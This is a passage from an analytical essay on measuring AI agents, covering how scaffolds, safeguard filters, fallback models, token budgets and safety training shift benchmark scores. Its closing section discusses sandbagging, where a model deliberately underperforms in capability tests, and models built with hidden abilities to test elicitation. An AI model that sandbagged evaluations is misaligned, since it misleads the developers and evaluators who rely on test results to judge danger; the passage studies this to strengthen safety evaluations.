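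Each scaffold's effect is its distance from the average, so subtracting it estimates how the model would score in an average scaffold from this experiment, not with no scaffold. Adding a fourth, better scaffold would raise that average and lower the effects of the other three.

### Whether 100 tasks support the reversals

Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, nine comparisons in all, and found that the order reversed in six. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by that margin in the minimal scaffold, and Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by the same margin in the improved one. Both pairs were tied in the first of the two runs.

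The other three reversals involve leads of 2 to 5 points. For these 100 tasks, the evidence that models and scaffolds interact is fairly good. No pair's score changed by more than one point between runs, which suggests an error of about 0.4 points in each average. The scores typically miss the additive prediction by about 1.3 points, more than that error would explain. Still, the runs agree more closely than one might expect. If just ten of the tasks had been toss-ups, two runs would typically have differed by about 2 points, so a third and fourth run would be useful.

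The evidence is much weaker for any other set of 100 tasks. If two models get different results on 15 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4 points, so a 2-point lead could easily reverse on a new sample. The evidence for the scaffolds' effect is stronger, because the full scaffold beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points with every model.

### Why the estimates disagree

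Three studies that split up scores in this way reached very different conclusions.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three with nearly equal coding scores | Three, from deliberately bare to elaborate | Variance across scaffolds is 7.8 times the variance across models |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three of very different ability | Two that differ mainly in how the model requests tools | Scaffold 1.5% of explained variance, model's reasoning ability 41.4% |
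| Wang and colleagues | Five open models | Five released products | Model 58%, scaffold 12%, interaction 12%, repeated runs 18% |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it grows quickly as scores spread out. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (44.6, 45.3 and 45.4), which almost guarantees a small variance across models. They also built their scaffolds to differ, which makes a large variance across scaffolds likely. Their ratio still understates the contrast because, as Wang and colleagues prove, both variances in it include the interaction between model and scaffold. With the interaction separated out, the scaffold accounts for 87.6% of the variation between the nine scores, the interaction for 9.5% and the model for 2.9%.

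Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar ability. They acknowledge having no independent test of similarity, since scaffolds also influenced the leaderboard they used. Within those limits, the claim is useful for choosing among the best models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, six leading models in one standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was moved from that scaffold to Claude Code.

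Ríos-García and colleagues made roughly the opposite choices in their study of scientific tasks. Their models range from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while their two scaffolds differ only in how the model requests tools. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single text, and in the other it uses the structured format that model providers offer. They also count tools as part of the environment, so a better set of tools could not have raised the scaffold's share. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, varied the tools and credited the effect to the scaffold.

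The 41.4% doesn't exactly measure the model's share either. Ríos-García and colleagues measured reasoning ability with separate questions for each scientific field, so the figure partly reflects how one model's ability varies across fields. It is also a share of the variance their statistical model explained, not the total variance.

How much the scaffold appears to matter relative to the model can depend on which models are compared. One set of Wang and colleagues' medical tasks requires an agent to find facts in long patient histories. With all five models, the variance across scaffolds on these tasks was 0.64 times the variance across models. When they kept only three of the models, with the same tasks and scaffolds, the ratio rose to 1.45. The second ratio alone would suggest that the scaffold matters more than the model.

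On the patient histories and a set of clinical calculations, much of the scaffold's share reflects whether the system delivered an answer rather than how good its answers were. For a single model, the answer rate differed by as much as 54 percentage points between scaffolds. One product, ZeroClaw, hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations with one of the models. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

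### Shares of variance and causes

Even a perfectly measured share of variance would not tell us how much of a score the scaffold caused. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument in 1974 about attempts to separate the contributions of genes and environments to human traits with the same statistics. We can measure two men's contributions to a wall by counting the bricks each laid, but not if one mixed the mortar and the other laid the bricks. An analysis of variance describes how differences between individuals in one population relate to differences in their genes and environments. In a population with other genes or environments, the shares can change even though genes and environments still affect the trait in the same way.

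Models and scaffolds often depend on each other. Suppose a task succeeds only if the model finds a correct plan and the scaffold preserves it to the end. The chance of success is then the product of the two probabilities. If one experiment tests models that find the plan 80% and 90% of the time, in scaffolds that preserve it 30% and 90% of the time, the scaffold accounts for 98% of the variance in success rates. If another tests models that succeed at their part 30% and 90% of the time, in scaffolds that succeed at theirs 80% and 90% of the time, the model accounts for 98%. The shares differ only because the experiments tested different ranges of models and scaffolds. In both, a scaffold that always lost the plan would reduce every score to zero. If everyone used the same scaffold, its share of the variance would be zero, even though no model could do the task without it.

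A scaffold's average effect can be close to zero even when the choice of scaffold changes every model's score. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 98 tasks from real scientific work, tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex. The models averaged 37.1 in Claude Code and 37.2 in Codex. But Claude Code scored 14.1 points higher than Codex with GLM-5.3-Flash and 6.6 points higher with Kimi K3, and 15.5 points lower with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.6 points lower with Seed2.1 Pro. GLM-5.3-Flash ranked second of the four in Claude Code and last in Codex.

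In the additive model, the scaffold alone accounts for almost none of the variation in those eight scores and the interaction accounts for about 53%, so there is no constant scaffold effect to subtract. Some of that 53% may be noise, because the published comparison gives one average score for each pair and no estimate of how much that score would change if the test were repeated.

A scaffold can also make the decisive choices, which leaves little for the model to influence. In a system that answers customers' emails, for example, the scaffold might sort each email with fixed rules, look up the order and select a prepared reply, so that the model only fills in the customer's name. Every model would score about the same, but that wouldn't show that the models are equally capable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, concludes that a score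 reflects the model only if the scaffold leaves the decisions to it. One way to check is to put a much weaker model into the scaffold. If the score hardly falls, the scaffold was responsible for most of it.

More scaffolding doesn't always leave the model with fewer choices. In the SWE-bench experiment, the best and worst models were 3.0 points apart in the minimal scaffold, 2.5 in the improved one and 5.0 in the full one. The full scaffold warns a model about failed edits and ineffective tests, but the model still has to decide how to respond. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that this exposed differences between models that the simpler scaffolds had hidden, although with only 100 tasks the wider spread could also be due to chance.

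### Adding abilities instead of scores

Percentages also make the subtraction harder, because a model that already solves 95% of tasks can't gain 10 points from any scaffold. One remedy is to measure gains in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The same improvement in ability can produce unequal gains in percentage points, since a gain of one unit of log-odds raises a 50% chance of success to 73% but a 95% chance only to 98%.

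Whether model and scaffold interact can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, for two models that each ran in a specialised programming scaffold and in a general one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so the scaffold's effect is additive on the percentage scale. In log-odds, Sonnet lost 1.4 units and GPT-5 lost 1.8, so there is an interaction on that scale.

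The strongest case for separating model from scaffold uses log-odds. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Their model is

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

Here each θ is an ability, β is the difficulty of a task, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The formula has no interaction term, so a scaffold with an ability of 1 adds one unit to the log-odds of success for every model on every task.

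Ge and colleagues tested the formula on public results from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. They held out certain pairs of model and scaffold, then predicted which tasks those pairs would solve. The remaining data included each model and each scaffold from the held-out pairs, but only in other combinations. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

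The additive formula scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A simple rule that used only each task's average success rate scored 0.852 and 0.839. An item response theory model fitted to all the data, including the held-out results, scored 0.949 and 0.935. So adding the two abilities achieved at least 80% of the improvement over the simple rule that was possible with this kind of statistical model.

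These numbers are less informative about close rankings than they look. Most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, since a rule that ignores the agent scores above 0.83. In a related test on 30 held-out pairs, Ge and colleagues compared each pair's predicted ability with its measured ability on the whole benchmark. The predictions were off by 0.79 units on average, about as accurate as testing a pair on ten randomly chosen tasks. If a pair has a 50% chance of solving a task, an error of that size would put the predicted chance at 31% or 69%. This is accurate enough to choose suitable test tasks for a new agent, but not to decide which of two leading models is better.

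The data also need enough overlap between models and scaffolds. Suppose a model has run in only one scaffold, and no other model has used that scaffold. Their combined ability might be estimated at 3, but 2 for the model and 1 for the scaffold would fit the results as well as 1 and 2, so the division would depend on the statistician's starting assumptions. Ge and colleagues used two other benchmarks on which every model had the same scaffold, so those results can't be used to compare scaffolds. They warn that their formula may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. Patterns like the opposite effects of Claude Code and Codex in *SciWorkBench* would break it.

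Broad rankings seem to hold up across scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Changing the scaffold made exact scores harder to predict but left the order of the models mostly stable. This is compatible with the reversals among similar models, because an interaction of a few points can't change the order of two models that are 30 points apart.

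### Why more tasks cannot replace more scaffolds

The usual response to an uncertain ranking is to test on more tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) calculated when this helps, using data from 22 benchmarks and about 31,000 task attempts. They applied generalizability theory, a method from educational testing for assessing whether a ranking would hold under different test conditions.

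Reliability here runs from 0, where a ranking reflects only the conditions of the test, to 1, where it would be the same under any similar conditions. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models by themselves. A leaderboard that ranks systems very reliably can therefore be a poor guide to which model is best.

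The formula for ranking models on one benchmark explains the difference:

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_R/(t × s))

V_M is the variance of the lasting differences between models, which the test is meant to detect. V_MT comes from models that suit some tasks better than others, and V_MS from models that suit some scaffolds better than others, which is the interaction from the additive model. V_R is all remaining variation. There are t tasks and s scaffolds. The scaffold's own effect doesn't appear, because an effect that raises all models equally can't change their order.

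Adding tasks reduces only the terms divided by t, so V_MS/s stays the same however many tasks there are. Suppose V_M = 1, V_MT = 1, V_MS = 0.8 and V_R = 3.29. The first three values are invented, and Hardy and colleagues' statistical model fixes the last.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
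| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.89 |

Using four times as many scaffolds adds 0.20, while using ten times as many tasks adds only 0.02 and takes more than twice as many runs. With two scaffolds, a model may rank highly because both happen to suit it, and adding tasks only measures that fit more precisely. Hardy and colleagues found the same limit in their data: even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097.

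When the aim is to rank systems, the match between model and scaffold is part of what the test should measure, so V_MS counts as signal instead of noise. The scaffold's own effect also counts as signal. If that effect and the match between scaffolds and tasks each have a variance of 0.5, the 50 tasks in the first row rank systems with a reliability of 0.96.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree in ranking the models on the same tasks. On the same scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. These estimates rest on few scaffolds. Of the nine benchmarks they took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, six had two scaffolds and three had three. USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, had 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model can have run in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues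 can still make an estimate by using starting assumptions and data from other benchmarks, but these don't replace the missing runs.

Their formula also treats the tested scaffolds as a random sample of current ones. That suits someone who wants to know how a model will do in a typical scaffold. It is less suitable for a company that will try several scaffolds and keep the best, or for a safety evaluator who wants the highest score anyone could reach. A model with a modest average might beat all others in one scaffold, and only its result there would matter to the company or the evaluator.

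### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

Many people expect these complications to fade as models get better. According to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. A scaffold that supplies a plan should then add little to a model that plans well. Hu and colleagues' results on bug fixing fit this expectation, since an elaborate scaffold helped weaker models more than stronger ones.

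Zhang, Xu and colleagues disagree. They point out that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved, but this isn't evidence of how much the scaffolds add. They also argue that a model receives only the information its scaffold passes on, so no improvement in the model can make up for an error message that never reaches it. This is a good reason to think that an agent will always need an adequate scaffold. It doesn't follow that adequate scaffolds will continue to differ much from one another, because they might all pass on the error message.

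A shrinking gap on a fixed benchmark can also be misleading. In the item response model, a scaffold that adds one unit of ability raises a 10% chance of success to 23%, a 50% chance to 73% and a 95% chance to 98%. As models improve, the gap in percentage points first widens and then narrows, although the scaffold's effect on ability never changes. A test of the claim therefore needs some tasks that are still difficult for the best models.

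Starace's experiment used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Before collecting the data, Starace registered predictions, including that scaffolds would make less difference to the most capable models. Five models attempted 53 questions from the easier Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was the simple ReAct loop. In the second, the model wrote a full plan before acting. In the third, the model was in turn a planner, an actor and a rater who reviewed the progress.

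The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. It leaves out attempts affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

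On Level 1, the gap shrinks as Anthropic's models get more capable, as Starace predicted. It doesn't on Level 2, where Opus, the most capable of the three, has the largest gap of any model. The scaffolds' effects, measured in log-odds, also differed between models by more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001).

The log-odds scale doesn't remove the contrast between the two levels for Opus. On Level 2, it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with three roles, a gain of 1.4 log-odds units. The same gain on Level 1 would have taken it from 83% in ReAct to about 95%, but its scores in the three scaffolds were only 3 points apart on that level. So the scaffolds seem to have affected Opus's scores more on harder questions.

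But the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It gave the model an interactive web browser, while the two planning scaffolds gave it web search and a text editor. With both levels combined, the planning scaffolds outperformed ReAct by nearly the same amount for Opus, 1.20 and 1.29 units. Almost all of the difference is therefore between scaffolds that also had different tools, and planning or review may have had little to do with it. Starace acknowledges that only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds isolates the effect of the loop's structure.

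That cleaner comparison gives mixed results. Haiku, the weakest model, did much worse on Level 1 when it had to write a full plan first, solving only 22.6% of the questions. Opus performed about the same with either planning scaffold. These two results support the idea that structure matters less to stronger models. Gemini is the exception. With identical tools, it scored 86.0% on Level 2 when it planned first and 75.2% with the three roles, a difference of nearly 11 points.

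The smallest gaps in the table may be due to chance alone. If each score had a random error of 3 points, the best and worst scores of three equally good scaffolds would typically differ by about 5 points, roughly the gap Starace found for GPT-5.5.

Starace also planned to turn on the models' reasoning modes but left them off because the cost was unpredictable. A model that reasons at length before acting may need less help from a planning scaffold, so the gaps on Level 2 might be smaller in normal use. Repeating the experiment with reasoning on and the same tools in all three scaffolds would show how much of Opus's 28 points remains.

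## Limits that products put on a model

Companies limit their products to control costs and prevent misuse. Starace, for example, left the reasoning modes off to control costs. Whether a limit hides an ability or removes it depends largely on whether the limit changes the model's weights. If the weights stay the same, testers can run the same network with and without the limit and compare the results.

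### One model under two sets of safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, states that the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has filters that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations, for whom Anthropic relaxes some of the filters.

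Mythos 5.1 is the same network with fewer constraints, though one passage overstates this by describing it as having no safeguards. In one safety test, Anthropic ran it with every filter except those for cybersecurity. Its training also makes it refuse many malicious requests.

In its summary of results, Anthropic gives a single score for the pair on nearly every test. This is reasonable when the filters never activate, because the two versions are then the same system. The exception is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks from fields such as computational biology and physics simulation. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The 5.1-point difference is about twice its standard error, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. The previous pair differed in the same direction, with Mythos 5 scoring 45% and Fable 5 scoring 42%.

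Anthropic does not explain the gap. The filters are the obvious explanation, but passing a few typical tasks to a slightly weaker model would not lower the score this much. Claude Opus 5, which takes over some of the requests that Fable 5.1's filters block, scored 52.3% on the same test. If the blocked tasks were typical, Opus 5 would have had to do about 60% of all the tasks to lower the score from 60.9% to 55.8%. Perhaps the filters ended some attempts, or passed tasks to an older model that did much worse on them. Separate scores for the tasks on which no filter intervened would help show whether the filters caused the gap, since the two versions should score the same on those tasks.

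### What "with fallback" means

When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, a different model can answer it. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answered those about biology. A score "with fallback" therefore measures a system of more than one model.

Testers don't have to use fallback. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when a program called the earlier Fable 5 directly and a filter flagged the request, the program got a refusal unless the tester had turned fallback on. Testers had to choose between a "pure" evaluation, which tried to exclude Opus 4.8's influence, and a "practical" one, which included refusals and fallbacks.

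How often fallback happens depends on the test and on what is counted. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5, but the testing company Artificial Analysis found it on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mainly on science questions. On a set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found it 2% of the time. When Fable 5.1 rebuilt software in a benchmark called ProgramBench, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but it completed under 1% of all turns.

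A rough calculation shows that the rule for scoring blocked tasks can change which model ranks higher. On one version of the index, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 with fallback a score of 60 and Opus 4.8 alone a score of 56. Suppose that 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, that these tasks were of average difficulty, and that the index is a simple average. Fable 5 would then have scored about 60.3 if it had answered every task itself, barely more than it scored with fallback. If testers had counted the blocked tasks as failures, it would have scored about 55.5, slightly below Opus 4.8.

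Anthropic scores safeguard interventions differently on different tests. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer through its screen, Fable 5.1 got zero on any task where a safeguard intervened. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of office and business software, a fallback model did some or all of the work in 11 of 324 attempts, and filters ended another four, which counted as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, while Opus 5 scored 80.6% with its filters off. If the four stopped attempts had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%. If all 15 affected attempts had failed and would have succeeded without the safeguards, its score without them would have been 82.4%. We therefore can't tell from the published scores which model's weights are better at these tasks.

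### Filters and trained refusals

A filter masks an ability without removing it, so a developer can switch the filter off and measure the ability. Testing a model without its trained refusals requires a different set of weights. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version, which it describes as a version from the training process without any safeguards. It used this version for automated tests of whether the model could help someone produce a known chemical or biological weapon, because the ordinary version tends to refuse such questions. It used Mythos 5.1 itself for automated cybersecurity tests. Its conclusions about what "the model" can do therefore come from at least two sets of weights.

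To apply a helpful-only result to the released model, one needs an argument such as this:

1. The helpful-only model succeeds at the task.
2. The two models differ in whether they attempt the task, but not in how often their attempts succeed.
3. So the released model would also succeed if it attempted the task.

Harding and Sharadin think preference training mostly changes what a model attempts, which supports the second premise. But the premise can fail in two ways. Refusal training might damage the model's knowledge as well as its willingness to use it, which would make the helpful-only score too high. The released model might also have had extra training that the helpful-only version didn't have, which would make the score too low. The second error is worse for a safety evaluator because it makes the released model look less dangerous than it is.

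Testers can check whether refusal training has damaged a model's knowledge by comparing versions with and without it on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. If both versions answer ordinary biology questions equally well, the training probably hasn't damaged the model's general knowledge of biology, though some knowledge that matters only for weapons could still be missing. Anthropic gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, so some testers can make this comparison.

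### What safety training costs

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have had the same safety training, so comparing them can't show how much that training reduced performance. We would need scores from the same network before and after the training.

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before it was trained on human feedback and 74.0% afterwards. The training apparently didn't lower its scores on these questions. However, it also taught the model to follow instructions, and a gain from that could have offset a small loss from the safety training. The model also became worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right, which exam scores don't measure.

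*Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that open reasoning models got worse at reasoning after further training to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, blunt refusals made the models safer than training on examples with longer reasoning, but it also harmed their reasoning more. Because the study added safety training as a separate last step, it may overstate the loss of reasoning ability when a developer mixes safety examples with other training.

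A lower score after safety training also doesn't prove that the ability is gone. A model trained to think briefly and refuse may have learned to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. One test, suggested by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, is whether a short prompt or a few examples can restore the old score. If so, the ability was still in the weights and the training had hidden it. If only extensive retraining restores the score, the training probably removed something.

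### Scores that rise with the budget

A cap on tokens, like a filter, doesn't change the model's weights. But a filter is either on or off, whereas testers can always raise the cap. If scores level off as the cap rises, testers could treat that level as the model's own score, but if scores keep rising, there is no obvious point at which to stop raising the cap.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured such curves. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. All six ran in the same simple scaffold, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per task. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right (or a partial score). In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

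The table compares scores at the usual published budget with scores at the largest budget tested. The last column divides the gain in score by the increase in budget, measured on a logarithmic scale, so that the five benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
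| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench is small only because the budget rose by little more than a third. All six models were still improving on it at the limit, at a rate of at least one point per tenfold increase in budget. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

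The scoring behind these curves is also lenient, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved once any submission is right, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. Someone who can't recognise the right answer wouldn't benefit from that earlier submission. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

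Cybersecurity provides the clearest cases of scores that keep rising as the token budget grows. AISI gave ten models 71 exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which an ordinary user could easily afford. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% on two longer simulated attacks when the budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

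This is partly because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the time a skilled person needs for a task doubles, the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it rise by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. A fixed token cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours long with 50 million.

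The measured speed of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in these task lengths is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for some of its measurements, even though it knows this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the task length at which they start to fail.

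A curve that levels off doesn't necessarily show the model's limit, because the scaffold may have nothing useful left for the model to do. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the software indicated whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 when it didn't. With the same weights, the success rate levels off at different heights depending on the feedback. Feedback is also a form of help, since someone has to know the answer to give it.

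A model's score with an unlimited budget would not isolate its own ability where software checks each answer and allows another try, because even random guessing would eventually succeed, as with pass@k at a huge k. A practical limit makes the score informative again, but then the score depends on the limit.

AISI concludes that a model's capability is a curve across budgets rather than a single number, so a comparison between two models should state the budget. It finds that the gap between newer and older models usually widens as the budget grows, so newer models tend to stay ahead overall. However, they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

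### When settings make a product worse

The company usually chooses which point on such a curve its customers get. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 at five levels of reasoning effort, the model's score on the index rose from 58 at the lowest to 66 at the highest, while its output tokens rose elevenfold. The four next-best models scored between 61 and 63 at their highest settings. A company's choice of default effort can therefore matter more to its customers than the choice between leading models.

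Anthropic changed such a default in March 2026, and Claude Code users soon complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

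- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the model carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
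- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower with the instruction, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

In the notation for scores, the first change reduced B, the second damaged H and the third added a written rule to C. The second change had much the same effect as ARC Prize's Standard scaffold, which also discards a model's private reasoning between steps. According to Anthropic, programmers who called the models directly were unaffected, so the same weights were still giving normal results elsewhere. This is good evidence that the models' ability was hidden rather than lost, though it rests on the company's own account. The 3% drop is the only effect size Anthropic published.

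Anthropic's usual evaluations didn't at first reproduce the problems. An evaluation that runs the model under fixed conditions would miss a fault that appears only when someone returns to an old session. To catch it, testers would have had to use the public product as customers did.

Faults can also occur in the software that serves the model, below the level of the scaffold. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. One bug sometimes excluded the most probable token when the software picked the next one, so the text could be wrong even when the network's probabilities were good.

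OpenAI's trouble at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 differed because users could get different weights. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a family of models. According to VentureBeat, a router assigned each request to one of them, with or without extended reasoning. Part of the router failed for some of the first day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" as a result. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT would also switch users to smaller versions when they reached their message limits. A user who judged "GPT-5" that day may have judged a smaller model, or the right model without its extended reasoning.

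### Changed behaviour mistaken for lost ability

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June versions. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

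Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the first test were prime. When they tried numbers that weren't, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version was checking. The model's default answer had changed, and the old one was correct for every number in the test. In the programming test, the June version had begun to add formatting marks that help a chat window display code. The test ran each answer exactly as written, so the marks alone could make a correct program fail.

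Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the tests showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. They thought the complaints had some basis, since a change in behaviour can break prompts and programs that people have built around a model. Their argument shows only that these two results weren't evidence of a loss, so GPT-4 may still have lost some abilities. Unlike the changes to Claude Code, this one came with new weights, so nobody could find out by switching a setting back.

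A similar pattern appeared in 2026 on FrontierCode, a benchmark of programming tasks that fails any change outside the files a task concerns, even a helpful one. Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort and lower at high effort and above. Anthropic found that the model's pass rate on the criteria for correct code kept rising with effort, but so did the number of small, unrequested edits, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. Instructing the model to be brief and avoid unnecessary comments reduced these edits, which suggests that much of the decline came from a habit that a sentence in the prompt could change.

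## Estimating the most a model can do

Testers who never thought to tell Fable 5.1 to be brief would have had no sign that its FrontierCode score understated what it could do.

Success is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. If a model does a task reliably without being given the answer, it can do that task under those conditions, whereas a failure shows only that this way of eliciting the ability didn't work. After 100 independent failures, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about 3% under the conditions of the test, but those failures don't limit how high the rate might be with a different prompt or scaffold.

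A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability the more often the testing method works on models that have it. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task. If their method draws out an existing ability 90% of the time, a failure should lower their estimate to 9%. If it works only 30% of the time, a failure should lower it to 41%. To measure how often a method works, researchers need models whose abilities they already know, so they have built models and deliberately hidden abilities in them.

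### What an upper bound has to assume

A developer who wants to show that a model is not dangerous needs an upper bound on its performance. The argument for one runs roughly as follows:

1. The testers' best score on a set of test tasks was s.
2. Nobody who gets access to the model will draw much more out of it than the testers did.
3. The model will not perform much better in use than it did in the test for reasons of its own.
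4. The dangerous task is at least as hard for the model as the test tasks.
5. So the model's performance on the dangerous task will not be much above s.

A developer can support premise 2 by comparing its testers' resources with those of likely attackers. If fifty specialists spent three months trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and the likely attackers are small groups with less time and skill, the specialists' best result is a reasonable upper limit on the help those attackers could get. Both sides can use better techniques as they are published, and a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test with them. The comparison is much harder to make if the developer releases the weights, because the specialists would have to match everybody who works on the model in later years.

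Premise 3 is about the model, which might do worse in a test than in ordinary use because the test prompts happen not to suit it, or because it is sandbagging, which means performing below its ability, either because it was trained to or as a strategy. A developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely, for example because the model is too weak to plan it, or because its scores follow the trend of earlier models and fall steadily as tasks get harder. The developer can instead train the model to do well on tasks like those in the test.

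Training supports premise 3 only if it covers the tasks on which the model underperforms. Suppose a model underperforms on one task out of ten, and testers train it on five tasks chosen at random and test it on the other five. That task has an even chance of being among the five test tasks, in which case the model may still underperform on it after training.

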